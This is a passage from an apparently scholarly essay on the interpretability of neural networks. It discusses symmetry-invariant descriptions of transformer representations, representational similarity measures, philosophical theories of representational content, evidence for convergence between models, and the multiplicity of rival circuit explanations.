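François and Ravera treat the vectors that pass between layers separately from the weights inside attention heads. They collect the vectors in a matrix X with one row per token. A rotation of the latent space changes X but not the Gram matrix G = XXᵀ, which contains the dot product of every pair of rows. For h₁, h₂ and h₃, the rows of G are (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2). G determines X up to a rotation or reflection.

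They then sketch an attention mechanism that uses only the Gram matrix, G. The score between tokens i and j is a learned function of their dot product and their squared lengths. Softmax turns the scores into a matrix of weights, P, and each token's new vector is a weighted average of the old ones. The new Gram matrix is PGPᵀ, so one can run these layers without choosing coordinates.

This prototype is much more limited than ordinary attention. It has no value or output matrices, because a generic learned matrix would single out particular directions. If two tokens have vectors of equal length, the score between them is also the same in both directions, whereas in ordinary attention it can be high in only one. François and Ravera suggest a more flexible kernel XMXᵀ with a learned matrix M, and list it among the invariants. But if X becomes XUᵀ, the kernel stays the same only if M becomes UMUᵀ,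 so with a fixed M it depends on the coordinates.

Their other construction keeps the vectors but derives the axes from the tokens. The singular value decomposition, or SVD, factors X as U_XΣV_Xᵀ. The columns of V_X are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the tokens spread along each of them. Using V_Xᵀ as the dressing field gives the dressed vectors XV_X. In the example, the main direction is the diagonal through h₃, and the dressed versions of h₁, h₂ and h₃ are (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (1.41, 0). If all the vectors were rotated first, the axes would rotate with them, and the numbers would be the same apart from signs.

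An axis can point either way, so one needs a rule to fix its sign. When the tokens spread equally in two directions, any rotation of those two axes is equally good. Removing h₃ causes this, because h₁ and h₂ alone have no main direction. The axes also depend on every token in the sequence, so adding a word at the end of a sentence can change the dressed coordinates of the first word, even if the model's own vector for that word stays the same.

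For the weights in an attention head, François and Ravera use the products W_QᵀW_K and W_OW_V. The score between two tokens is xᵢᵀW_QᵀW_Kxⱼ, so it depends on the query and key matrices only through their product. This holds whether the allowed changes to queries and keys are only rotations or all invertible changes that cancel, so the earlier disagreement about the size of the group of allowed changes does not matter here. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) gives the version with biases and points out that adding a constant to all the scores one token assigns does not change softmax's output either. Therefore, only the differences between those scores affect the output.

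A small attention head shows both the invariance and its limits. Suppose each token has two coordinates, and the head has one query coordinate and one key coordinate.

| | W_Q | W_K | Rows of W_QᵀW_K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 2) | (3, 1) | (3, 1), (6, 2) |
| Queries doubled, keys halved | (2, 4) | (1.5, 0.5) | (3, 1), (6, 2) |

The second row of the product is twice the first, and the rows of any product such a head can produce are multiples of each other. In general, the rank of the product, its number of independent rows, can't exceed the dimension d_h of the head. In the smallest GPT-2, where d = 768 and d_h = 64, the product has 589,824 entries but only 94,208 degrees of freedom. Adjusting all the entries freely during training would allow a larger class of models. François and Ravera suggest either reducing the rank after every training step or writing the product as AB, where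 A and B are thin matrices. The factored form brings the redundancy back, because (AS)(S⁻¹B) = AB for any invertible S.

They also consider keeping the usual weights and removing the part of every training step that runs along the orbit. This requires a rule for which directions are perpendicular to the orbit, and they acknowledge that no rule is canonical and that the choice affects training.

The query-key and output-value products are invariant only under changes of basis inside the attention head. Rotating the residual stream by U turns W_OW_V into UW_OW_VUᵀ, which changes the matrix's entries but not its eigenvalues. The attention scores between actual tokens also stay the same. With rotary position encoding, each distance between tokens needs its own query-key product. François and Ravera leave position encoding out of their main formulas.

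The paper reports no experiments and does not claim that an invariant transformer would train faster or predict better. It proposes comparing one with a standard model of the same size. The paper supports the relational view by showing that much of what attention does can be described without coordinates, but it gives no evidence that such a description is easier to understand or use.

### Invariants already in use

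Interpretability researchers were using some of these quantities before anyone called them dressed. In 2021, Nelson Elhage, Neel Nanda, Catherine Olsson and others described attention heads by a query-key circuit, which determines which positions a head attends to, and an output-value circuit, which determines what it passes on. These circuits are the two products above, as *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out. When Theus and colleagues align transformers, they treat these circuits as the canonical representation of a head, so they don't need to search for the right change of basis inside each head.

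Relative representations are a second example, for vectors. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) replace each latent vector with the list of its cosines with the vectors of a chosen set of inputs, called anchors. According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), this makes it possible to join the first part of one network to the last part of another without further training, even if the two have different random seeds or architectures. If the anchors are translations of each other, the method can also connect models of different languages.

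That is good evidence that separately trained networks arrange inputs in similar ways. But cosines are invariant only if the networks differ by a rotation, a reflection or a common change of scale. With h₁ as the anchor, the shear changes the relative representation of h₂ from 0 to 0.71. Moschella and colleagues note that other similarity functions could provide other invariances, and that the effect of anchor choice needs more research. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) addresses both points.

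Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) constructed an inner product for language models that is preserved under every invertible change. A model scores each possible next word by the dot product of its final latent vector λ with the word's unembedding vector γ. Park, Choe and Veitch represent a concept such as male or female as the direction of the difference between two unembedding vectors, for example those of "king" and "queen". They call two concepts causally separable if the concepts can vary independently, and they require the inner product to make the directions of such concepts perpendicular (*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, 2025).

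The proposed inner product is γᵀΣ⁻¹γ′, where Σ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) gives the equivalent procedure of multiplying every unembedding vector by Σ^(−1/2) and taking ordinary dot products. If λ changes to Dλ, each unembedding vector γ must change to D⁻ᵀγ to preserve the scores, and Σ⁻¹ then changes to DΣ⁻¹Dᵀ. The factors of D cancel, so the inner product is invariant. Adding the same vector to every γ, which leaves the softmax output unchanged, also has no effect because it changes neither the covariance nor the differences between unembedding vectors that represent concepts.

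This inner product also gives a consistent way to convert readouts into directions, which Yao and colleagues showed to be missing. One can add a concept's vector Σ⁻¹γ to λ to steer the model towards that concept, though how well this works is an empirical question. *When Language Representations Interact* reports that independent concepts tend to be only approximately perpendicular, and the algebra does not guarantee even that.

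### Whitening and the choice of data

The same construction works with representations in place of unembedding vectors. Let S be the sum of hhᵀ over a set of inputs. When D multiplies every h, S becomes DSDᵀ, so

(Dh₁)ᵀ(DSDᵀ)⁻¹(Dh₂) = h₁ᵀS⁻¹h₂.

For the three vectors of the example, the calculation is as follows.

| | Original | After the shear |
|---|---|---|
| h₁, h₂, h₃ | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1) |
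| Rows of S | (2, 1), (1, 2) | (6, 3), (3, 2) |
| Rows of 3S⁻¹ | (2, −1), (−1, 2) | (2, −3), (−3, 6) |
| h₁ᵀh₂ | 0 | 1 |
| h₁ᵀS⁻¹h₂ | −1/3 | −1/3 |

The ordinary dot product changes from 0 to 1, while the whitened one stays at −1/3 (a whitened cosine of −1/2). Cain calls whitening a gauge choice, but by Berghofer and François's test, computing the whitening matrix from the data is closer to dressing, except that the whitened vectors are still determined only up to a rotation. Taking their dot products removes that ambiguity.

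The result is invariant under D but still depends on the data. Without h₃, S is the identity matrix and h₁ᵀS⁻¹h₂ is 0. If the third vector is (1, −1) instead of (1, 1), h₁ᵀS⁻¹h₂ is +1/3. The network and its vectors for the first two inputs are the same in all three cases, yet a researcher could report that those two inputs are dissimilar, unrelated or similar.

The reason is that −1/3 depends on all three vectors, not just h₁ and h₂. The matrix of their whitened dot products has the rows (2/3, −1/3, 1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 1/3, 2/3), and every entry can be calculated from the equation h₁ + h₂ − h₃ = 0 alone. In general, the whitened matrix contains exactly the linear relations among the vectors in the dataset. There are no such relations between h₁ and h₂ by themselves, since an invertible matrix can turn any two independent vectors in the plane into any other independent pair.

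### When the group is too large

The main objection to the relational view is that a large enough group leaves nothing to interpret. If a dataset has no more inputs than the latent space has dimensions, and the inputs' vectors are linearly independent, then no linear relations hold among them and the whitened Gram matrix is always the identity. (With fewer inputs than dimensions, S has no inverse, but one can invert it on the directions that the data span.) For example, if a model with 768 latent dimensions represents 500 sentences with independent vectors, every pair of sentences has a whitened dot product of 0, so paraphrases look exactly as unrelated as random sentences. The same is true of any other model, trained or not, whose vectors for the sentences are independent.

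More data help only gradually. The diagonal entries of the whitened matrix average d/n when n inputs span all d dimensions, so 1,000 sentences would still give an average of 0.77 instead of 1. Enlarging the group to include all one-to-one maps, linear or not, would leave even less, only the fact of which inputs share a representation.

Kornblith and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, raised this problem for measures that compare whole networks. Canonical correlation analysis, or CCA, looks for the linear combinations of two networks' coordinates that correlate best, so no invertible change affects it. They used centred kernel alignment, or CKA, instead. If X and Y contain the two networks' representations of the same inputs, one per row and with the averages subtracted, linear CKA is

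‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It ignores rotations and overall scale but not other invertible changes, as *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) explains. For the three vectors and their sheared versions, CKA is 0.7, although the two networks compute the same function. CCA would give a perfect match.

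Kornblith and colleagues nevertheless found CKA more useful. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports that it identified corresponding layers in networks that differed only in their initial weights, while the CCA-type measures did not. So lengths and angles contain regularities that a fully invariant measure discards. This doesn't prove that these regularities are content, because training may produce similar angles in every run for reasons unrelated to what the network computes, just as Adam produces special axes. The two kinds of measure can also agree. For recurrent networks trained on three tasks, *Universality and individuality* found that both CKA and a relative of CCA separated the networks by architecture.

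A better reply from defenders of the relational view is that the group cannot be chosen freely and must consist of the changes the architecture allows. A linear layer before a linear readout allows every invertible matrix, and discarding angles is correct there because the computation does not depend on them. A ReLU layer allows only reordering and positive rescaling of its units, which leaves much more structure invariant.

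Suppose h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the outputs of two ReLU units. The shear is no longer a symmetry that the existing weights can absorb. The input with h₁ = (1, 0) activates only the first unit and the input with h₂ = (0, 1) activates only the second. This is true in every permitted copy, so the cosine of h₁ and h₂ is always 0. The cosine of h₁ and h₃ isn't invariant, because tripling the first unit's output changes h₃ to (3, 1) and raises the cosine from 0.71 to 0.95. But a unit that responds three times as strongly to one input as to another does so in every copy. Godfrey and colleagues speculate that the small symmetry group of ReLU networks may justify the common practice of interpreting single units instead of arbitrary combinations of them.

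| Quantity | Unchanged by | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| Whitened dot product, CCA | any invertible matrix | a linear layer before a linear readout |
| Cosine, linear CKA | rotation, reflection, common rescaling | spaces where rotation is the only freedom |
| Gram matrix | rotation, reflection | the same, if overall scale matters |
| Ratio of one unit's responses to two inputs | positive rescaling of each unit | ReLU units, once matched |

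Standard similarity measures often don't match the architecture's symmetries. Cosines and CKA are unchanged by rotations, which a ReLU layer doesn't allow, but change when units are rescaled separately, which it does allow. *Relative Representations* (2024) examines how the symmetries of nonlinearities relate to those that relative representations remove. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes measures that Godfrey and colleagues designed for exactly the ReLU group. One rescales every unit to a standard size, then finds the best match between the two networks' units.

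The reply works only to the extent that the architecture determines which changes belong to the group. Membership also depends on whether RMSNorm's gains count as part of the neighbouring weights and whether behaviour means logits or probabilities. Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode features as directions, is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. A relational account of content has as many versions, so its defenders have to say which one they mean.

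Even with the right symmetry group, there can be very little invariant content in a hidden layer beyond what is already in the network's behaviour. In the three-weight network, the only invariant of the last two weights is their product, 15. Dressing the second hidden value, by multiplying it by the weight that follows, gives 30 in both versions, which is the network's output. For purely linear networks, the relational view therefore comes close to denying that hidden layers have any content of their own. Nonlinearities restore some of that content because they limit which changes preserve the function.

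### The price of removing a redundancy

In physics, some redundancies are easier to remove than others. François (2018), in *Artificial vs Substantial Gauge Symmetries*, calls a gauge symmetry artificial if the theory contains a local dressing field, one whose value at a point depends only on the fields at that point. Such a symmetry can be removed without giving up locality. If only non-local dressing fields exist, the symmetry is substantial, and the variables can be local or invariant, but not both.

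Physicists can add an artificial symmetry to a theory. Alexandre Proca's theory of a massive photon has no gauge symmetry. Ernst Stueckelberg added a field B and let it shift together with the potential A so that only the combination A − dB/μ matters, where μ is the photon's mass. Dressing A with B, which means using this combination as the new potential, gives back Proca's theory. Inserting D⁻¹D between two layers of a network, where D is any invertible matrix, does much the same. D can be chosen freely, and multiplying the matrices out removes that freedom.

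The electron is François's main example of a substantial symmetry. It has no single phase like the one used to dress the complex field above, so in 1955 Paul Dirac made it invariant using the electromagnetic potential. The dressed field creates, in Dirac's words, "an electron together with its Coulomb field", and the Coulomb field fills the surrounding space. François infers that substantial symmetries indicate non-local physical properties. Finding a local dressing field proves that a symmetry is artificial, but failing to find one is only provisional evidence that it is substantial. In *Gauge Symmetries, Symmetry Breaking, and Gauge-Invariant Approaches*, Berghofer, François, Friederich and colleagues (2021) regard only artificial symmetries as true surplus, and caution that the distinction may need revision in quantum theory.

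The distinction, applied loosely to networks, separates two kinds of invariant. The products W_QᵀW_K and W_OW_V use only the weights of one head, so the redundancy they remove resembles an artificial one. Anchors, Gram matrices and whitening describe the vector for one input using other inputs. Such a description is non-local in the sense that a single run of the network can't produce it, and it changes with the choice of the other inputs, as the change from −1/3 to 0 illustrates.

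François's inference to non-local properties does not carry over so easily to learned representations. Locality matters in physics because influences travel through space at a limited speed, but the inputs in a dataset are not related in this way. The inference is open to dispute even in physics, since Berghofer, François and colleagues now explain the Aharonov–Bohm effect, a standard example of apparent non-locality in electromagnetism, by local interactions of dressed fields.

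A network's own weights sometimes make it possible to compare two vectors without using other inputs. In the example, the product of the outputs, (Wh₁)(Wh₂) = 2 · 3 = 6, is the same before and after the shear and requires no third input. This product omits any difference between the vectors that doesn't affect the readout, which is a serious loss with one output but a small one with tens of thousands. The inner product of Park, Choe and Veitch also relies on weights, since Σ comes from the model's unembedding vectors and not from a researcher's test set. One still has to decide how much each word in the vocabulary should count.

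## The case that representations are structures the model uses

The relation h₃ = h₁ + h₂ holds in every copy of the example network, but the three vectors could stand for sentences, faces or chess positions. Invariance alone therefore doesn't determine what a vector represents. On a third view, representations are real parts of a network, and one of them represents a wheel because of its place among the network's other states and its role in producing the output, not because of its coordinates.

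### Roles instead of coordinates

Researchers use the word "feature" both for a direction in latent space and for the thing it represents, such as a wheel in a picture. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend using philosophers' distinction between a representation's vehicle, the internal state that carries the information, and its content, the external condition that the state represents. A change of basis alters the vehicle's coordinates, but if the weights that produce and read the vehicle change to match, its role stays the same, and on this view so does its content.

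The view resembles sophisticated substantivalism, which holds that spacetime points exist but have no identity beyond their properties and relations. The second hidden values of networks A and B are both real. Although one is 6 and the other is 24, they have the same content because they stand in the same relations to the inputs and outputs.

The difficulty with symmetric spacetimes also arises in neural networks. Two ReLU units with the same incoming and outgoing weights play the same role, so a rule that identified units by their roles would count them as one. Lewis's answer works here too, because each unit has two equally good counterparts in a copy of the network.

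The parallel fails in two ways. First, A and B are two networks, not one network described twice, so at most two different vehicles have the same content, as with the Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers. Second, a spacetime point doesn't stand for anything else, whereas a network state must be about something to be a representation, and the debate about spacetime offers no account of what makes a state about something.

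Philosophers of science have more general names for such positions, and *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) applies them to research on networks. Structural realists think that structures exist in nature and that science discovers them, while structural idealists think that people impose them on experience. Eliminative structuralists believe that only structures exist. Non-eliminative structuralists also believe in the things that occupy places in a structure, but define them by those places. This last position is closest to the view described here. Culcu classified three of five machine learning papers as structural idealism, one as eliminative structuralism, one as non-eliminative structuralism, and none as structural realism. A sample of five papers, all coded by one person, is not enough to establish what the field believes.

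### Information, use and error

In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for representation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) restates them for a pattern of activations h(x) and a property Z. Suppose a language model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" or "are", and Z is the property of having a plural subject.

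- Information: h(x) correlates with Z strongly enough for a probe to predict Z from it.
- Use: if researchers remove the information about Z from h(x), the model does worse at its task, here by choosing the wrong verb more often.
- Misrepresentation: if researchers copy the information about Z from a sentence that has a plural subject into the activations for one that doesn't, the model becomes more likely to treat the second sentence as plural.

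A successful probe establishes only the first condition, since a network may carry information that no later layer uses.

The third test gives the same result in equivalent copies of a network. When the input is 2, the second hidden value is 12 in network A and 48 in network B. If researchers copy each value into a run of the same network with the input 1, both networks output 60 instead of 30.

Suppose researchers test whether the model uses the direction (0, 1) by erasing it from h₃ = (1, 1), which means subtracting the vector's perpendicular projection onto that direction. This leaves (1, 0), and the output is 2. In the sheared copy, the same direction is (1, 1) and the vector is (2, 1), so erasing the direction in the same way leaves (0.5, −0.5), and the output is 0.5. The results differ because perpendicularity depends on the coordinates. To get the same result for both copies, researchers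 have to transform the rule for erasing along with the weights.

The conditions also don't settle what Z is. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use an example based on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. A state that normally responds to dogs may also respond to a horse in poor light. It then correlates better with "dog, or horse in poor light" than with "dog". If correlation determined content, the response to the horse would be correct. Harding's third condition requires that error be possible, but one still needs a reason to count this response as an error.

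A popular answer is that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and that it gets this function from a history of successful use. Donald Davidson imagined a case that is difficult for such theories. Lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally creates an exact duplicate of a person. This "Swampman" has no history, so on these theories its states would have no content. Network B is in a similar position if an engineer made it by rescaling A, because no training run produced its weights. It would be odd if A's hidden value represented something and B's did not, when both play the same role. Landau and Keren favour Nicholas Shea's more flexible theory, in which functions can also come from learning or design. B could then inherit its functions from A, since the engineer designed it to do what A does.

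### Structure as a source of content

Harding's conditions apply to one property at a time, but a map represents cities through the arrangement of its dots. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) defines a structural correspondence as a way of matching internal states to external things so that a pattern of relations among the states preserves a pattern of relations among the things. The two kinds of relation can differ. For example, place cells in a rat's brain respond to particular locations, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together. Several models of how rats plan routes use this correspondence between joint activity and distance.

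Williams reviews similar findings for language models. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared a standard space of perceived colours with the activations that colour words produce in BERT and two related models. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, and the correspondence was modest but statistically significant. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found directions in the latent spaces of Llama 2 and Pythia models along which historical events lie roughly in date order, and others that correspond to geographical position.

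Such correspondences can be too easy to find. The mathematician Max Newman raised this objection in 1928 against Bertrand Russell's view that science reveals only the structure of the world. Suppose that a network's hidden values for Lisbon, Rome and Athens are 4, 1 and 9. Define a relation R by listing its cases: Rome has R to Lisbon and to Athens, and Lisbon has R to Athens. R among the cities now exactly matches "smaller than" among the hidden values. But we copied R from the numbers, and we could do the same for any three objects. So if we claim only that some relation among the cities has the same structure as the hidden values, we have said nothing about the cities except that there are three of them.

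One reply is to specify the relation independently. "Lies west of" puts the cities in the order Lisbon, Rome, Athens, so the values 4, 1 and 9 do not match it. Only one of the six possible orders matches, and for ten cities only one in 3,628,800 does.

The objection returns when a researcher searches for a direction after the fact. If the vectors for ten cities are linearly independent, then for any ten numbers, some readout assigns those numbers to the cities. So one direction in a large latent space orders the cities from west to east, and another orders them alphabetically. A direction is evidence of geographical structure only if it correctly places cities that the researcher didn't use to find it.

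Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023) give this reply in defence of their own results in *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements*. They compared 14 language models with brain scans of people reading or listening to stories. They fitted a map from scans to word vectors on some words and tested it on others. In the best cases, the correct word was among the ten nearest for about a quarter of the scans, compared with under 1% by chance, and the match improved with model size. Their answer to Newman is that they specified the relation on both sides as closeness between vectors.

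This makes the similarity informative, but it doesn't show that either the brain or the model uses it. Li and colleagues also mention a second reply, traced to Rudolf Carnap, that structural similarity can ground content if the system uses the relations. Williams reports that philosophers broadly agree on a condition of this kind. The system must have a task, the result must depend on a component that structurally resembles things relevant to the task, and success must depend on how close the resemblance is. One could test this for the cities by swapping the positions of Lisbon and Athens in latent space and checking whether the model starts to describe Lisbon as east of Rome.

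The condition also rules out many relations that depend on coordinates. The shear changed the cosine between h₁ and h₂ without changing any output. Both copies succeed equally well, so the cosine can't explain their success. The scores that an attention head computes from queries and keys can explain it, because changing them changes what the head does. So a relation must be invariant to explain success, but invariance isn't sufficient.

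Williams concludes that the correspondences found so far don't establish that text-only language models represent the world. They could be coincidences, or side effects of a correspondence with something else, such as patterns in text, which resemble the world because people write about it. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's thought experiment illustrates the second possibility. An octopus taps an underwater telegraph cable and learns to imitate the messages, including ones about coconuts, without ever encountering a coconut. When a model only reads and writes text, it is hard to show that its success depends on resemblance to coconuts and not just to how people use the word. Williams still considers it a serious empirical possibility that these models represent the world.

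### Would success be a miracle?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a more general reason to believe that a network's features are real. They draw on Hilary Putnam's argument for scientific realism, the view that successful theories are approximately true and that the unobservable things they describe, such as electrons, exist. Putnam argued that if scientific theories were far from the truth, their accurate predictions about new cases would be a miracle, so it is more reasonable to believe that the theories are roughly true.

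In their version, a trained network takes the place of the theory. It compresses its training data and makes accurate predictions about inputs that were not in that data. They argue that this would be a miracle unless its representations corresponded at least roughly to things in the world. They conclude that we should be realists about features, and that each network contains a unique ideal explanation of its own behaviour, which they call its ur-explanation.

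They then apply the same argument to researchers' explanations of networks. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and these activations pass Harding's tests, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation were wrong.

The first argument counts somewhat against the idea that a network's internal states have nothing to do with its subject matter. But A and B are equally successful, so the argument doesn't favour either set of coordinates and supports at most what the two have in common. Their definition of a faithful explanation goes further, because it requires the explanation's intermediate values to match the network's activations closely. Read literally, the definition makes an explanation that gives 6 for the second hidden value faithful to A but not to B. To avoid this, the definition would have to require a match only up to the changes that the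 architecture allows.

Networks that succeed equally can also differ in more than coordinates. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which networks agreed in function but had misaligned internal representations. Success is therefore weak evidence for any particular internal structure. A less ambitious explanation of success is that training changes weights that predict badly and keeps those that predict well. This explains why the resulting network works, but not what its states represent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves accept that some networks memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb, so the argument can apply only where a network generalises well.

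The second application depends on how many wrong explanations would also pass the tests. Suppose that one in a hundred candidate explanations is right, and that right ones pass 95% of the time and wrong ones 5%. Out of 10,000 candidates, 95 right ones and 495 wrong ones pass, so a passing candidate has only a 16% chance of being right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that an earlier version of Putnam's argument neglected such base rates, and that current tests may provide much too weak evidence.

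The claim that the ur-explanation is unique is harder to defend. Williams and colleagues point out that biologists explain an organism in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to know, and that none of these is the only correct division. They suggest judging divisions of a network the same way, by how well they support prediction and intervention. Features can still be real on this view, because cells are real even though they are not the only correct level of description.

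### Do capable models converge?

If successful networks approximate the same world, they should come to resemble one another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that their argument could explain the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or other data.

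The main test used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model represented the images, and a language model represented the captions. For each image-caption pair, the researchers listed the ten nearest images and the ten nearest captions, then counted how many pairs appeared in both lists. Koepke and colleagues repeated this with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA and got an overlap of 0.135, an average of 1.35 shared items out of ten. Chance would give about 0.1. Huh and colleagues had found that the overlap grew with the language model's ability, but they found only a weak trend when they used CKA.

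In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. With a fixed number of inputs, the CKA similarity score of two unrelated representations rises with their number of dimensions. Researchers also usually report the best score among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the pairing of images and captions and recording the best score each time. If the real score is 0.40 and the shuffled scores rarely exceed 0.25, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.20.

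Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this reduced the correlation between linear CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

Koepke and colleagues object that neighbours among 1,024 images are not very close. In a small collection, both models may pick the same car picture because there is no better match. In a larger one, the vision model may find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between the two models' neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models or of language models kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62, so the size of the collection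 can't fully explain the drop. The overlap between images and text stayed stable only when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, at 1% of its size. Among a million images, the advantage of stronger language models disappeared when they compared ten neighbours and returned when they compared 1% of the collection.

They also tested whether the trend continues in newer language models. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, models stronger than those in the original study did not follow the trend, and their overlap with DINOv2 levelled off. But the trend partly continued on two of the original measures of language ability.

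In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) draw a different division. They compared minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs with the smallest possible total distance. These trees also overlapped more as capability grew, so the researchers argue that convergence is not only local. They then gave each shared link less weight if its length differed between the two models. For lengths of 1 and 1.1, their mildest setting gives a weight of 0.91 and the next one gives 0.00007. The trend flattened as they made this penalty stricter. Models' representations seem to match much better on which inputs are related than on how far apart those inputs are.

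Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute much of the conflict to some measures being stricter than others. Two models that agree on all distances must agree on all neighbours, but the reverse doesn't hold. For example, squaring the distances 1, 2 and 3 gives 1, 4 and 9, which changes the geometry but keeps the neighbours in the same order. They also show that every spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and that these links made up about 88% of the links the models shared. The trees therefore provide little independent evidence of convergence over long distances.

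Shi and colleagues also dispute the conclusion that global convergence disappears. For the first LLaMA models, correcting the best score among all layers for chance changed its correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. The researchers attribute such reversals to a chance level that rises with the number of dimensions the representations effectively use. When they compared only the middle or last layers, the corrected trend kept its original direction. Global convergence is therefore still an open question.

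| Relation compared | Change with language ability or model size |
|---|---|
| Ten nearest among about 1,000 inputs | Overlap grows, also after correction for chance (Gröger and colleagues), but levels off in newer models on reasoning benchmarks (Koepke and colleagues) |
| Ten nearest among a million inputs | No clear trend (Koepke and colleagues) |
| Links in a spanning tree | Overlap grows (You and colleagues), mostly because of nearest neighbours (Shi and colleagues) |
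| Shared links of similar length | Trend flattens as the required match becomes stricter (You and colleagues) |
| Overall similarity (CKA) | Trend largely disappears for the best pair of layers (Gröger and colleagues), but not for fixed layers (Shi and colleagues) |

### Shared structure and shared content

These results support the claim that vision and language models share coarse structure. Both kinds of model group things in roughly the same way, such as cars with cars, but the arrangement within each group is much less similar. The results do not establish that all capable models approach a single representation.

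The models may also not use the structure they share. Neighbour lists based on cosines can change when the function doesn't, as they did in Cain's experiment. Separately trained models nevertheless have similar lists, which shows what training tends to produce. To find out whether a model relies on these neighbours, researchers would have to change them and observe its behaviour.

Landau and Keren argue that similarity between models can't determine what either represents, because it leaves the disjunction problem unsolved. Two models might group the same inputs together because both respond to dogs, or to something that usually accompanies dogs.

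Convergence bears on one of Williams's rival explanations. DINOv2 learned from images without captions, so its agreement with a language model is hard to explain by patterns that exist only in text. Something about the things people photograph and describe probably shapes both models. However, both kinds of data come largely from the internet, where people choose what to show and mention, and the agreement covers only broad categories. The agreement makes it somewhat more likely that language models represent such categories of things in the world, but establishing that they do still requires tests of information, use and error on each model.

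## The case that the evidence leaves a model's content open

Tests of information, use and error can settle what a network represents only if rival accounts fail them. Sceptics argue that incompatible accounts of the same network often pass the same tests. If they are right, the evidence does not single out what the network represents or how it works, even after symmetries are removed.

### Redundant descriptions and rival algorithms

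Descriptions that differ only by a change of basis are equivalent, because each translates into the other. Rival mechanisms can't be translated into each other this way. For example, different algorithms can compute XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs a and b is 1. One algorithm computes "a or b" and "a and b", then checks that the first is true and the second false. Another computes "only a" and "only b", then checks whether either is true.

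| a, b | "a or b", "a and b" | "only a", "only b" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The "or/and" algorithm has the same internal state for the two middle rows and different states for the top and bottom rows. The "only" algorithm does the reverse. A one-to-one change of coordinates never changes which inputs share a state, so it can't turn one algorithm into the other.

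A network can still seem to fit both, because if its hidden vectors for the four inputs all differ, they contain enough information to work out all four intermediate values. Removing symmetries doesn't help. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that an exact match between a network and an algorithm carries over to a reparameterised network. Every network in an orbit therefore has the same rival explanations.

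### Counting explanations in small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They call two explanations incompatible if both serve the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, but they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

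Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, then applied the two main strategies of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks. One strategy begins by finding a circuit, a subset of units and connections that gives the right answers when everything else is removed. The network had 85 perfect circuits. The researchers then interpreted each unit as a logic gate in every way that fitted its activations, treating interpretations that differed only by swapping 0 and 1 as the same. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

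The other strategy begins with an algorithm and looks for units that carry its intermediate values. To test a candidate, researchers copy the units' values from a run on one input into a run on another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR. Both achieved perfect accuracy, and they could be placed in the network in 159 ways.

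As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm strategy. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

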